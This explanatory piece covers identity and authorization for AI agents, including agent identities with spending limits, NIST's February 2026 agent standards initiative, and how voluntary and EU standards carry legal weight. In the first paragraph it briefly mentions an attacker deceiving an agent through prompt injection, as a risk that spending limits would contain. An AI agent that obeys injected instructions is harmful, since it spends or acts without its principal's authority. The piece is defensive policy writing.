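If an AI agent logs in to a supplier's website with an employee's password, the supplier's records show an order from the employee. If the agent had its own identity, the records could show that an agent placed the order, for whom, and that it had permission to spend up to €500. The supplier could then automatically refuse a larger order and would know whom to contact if something went wrong. An attacker could still deceive the agent with a prompt injection, but the spending limit would cap the loss.

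In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. A NIST concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, considers how organisations could adapt existing login and permission standards to agents and link each action to the person or company that authorised it.

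NIST's standards are voluntary, but a customer can require them in a contract, and an injured person can cite them in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In the EU, official technical standards have more direct legal force, because a high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Those standards are delayed, so it is also taking longer to settle what counts as adequate logging and effective oversight.
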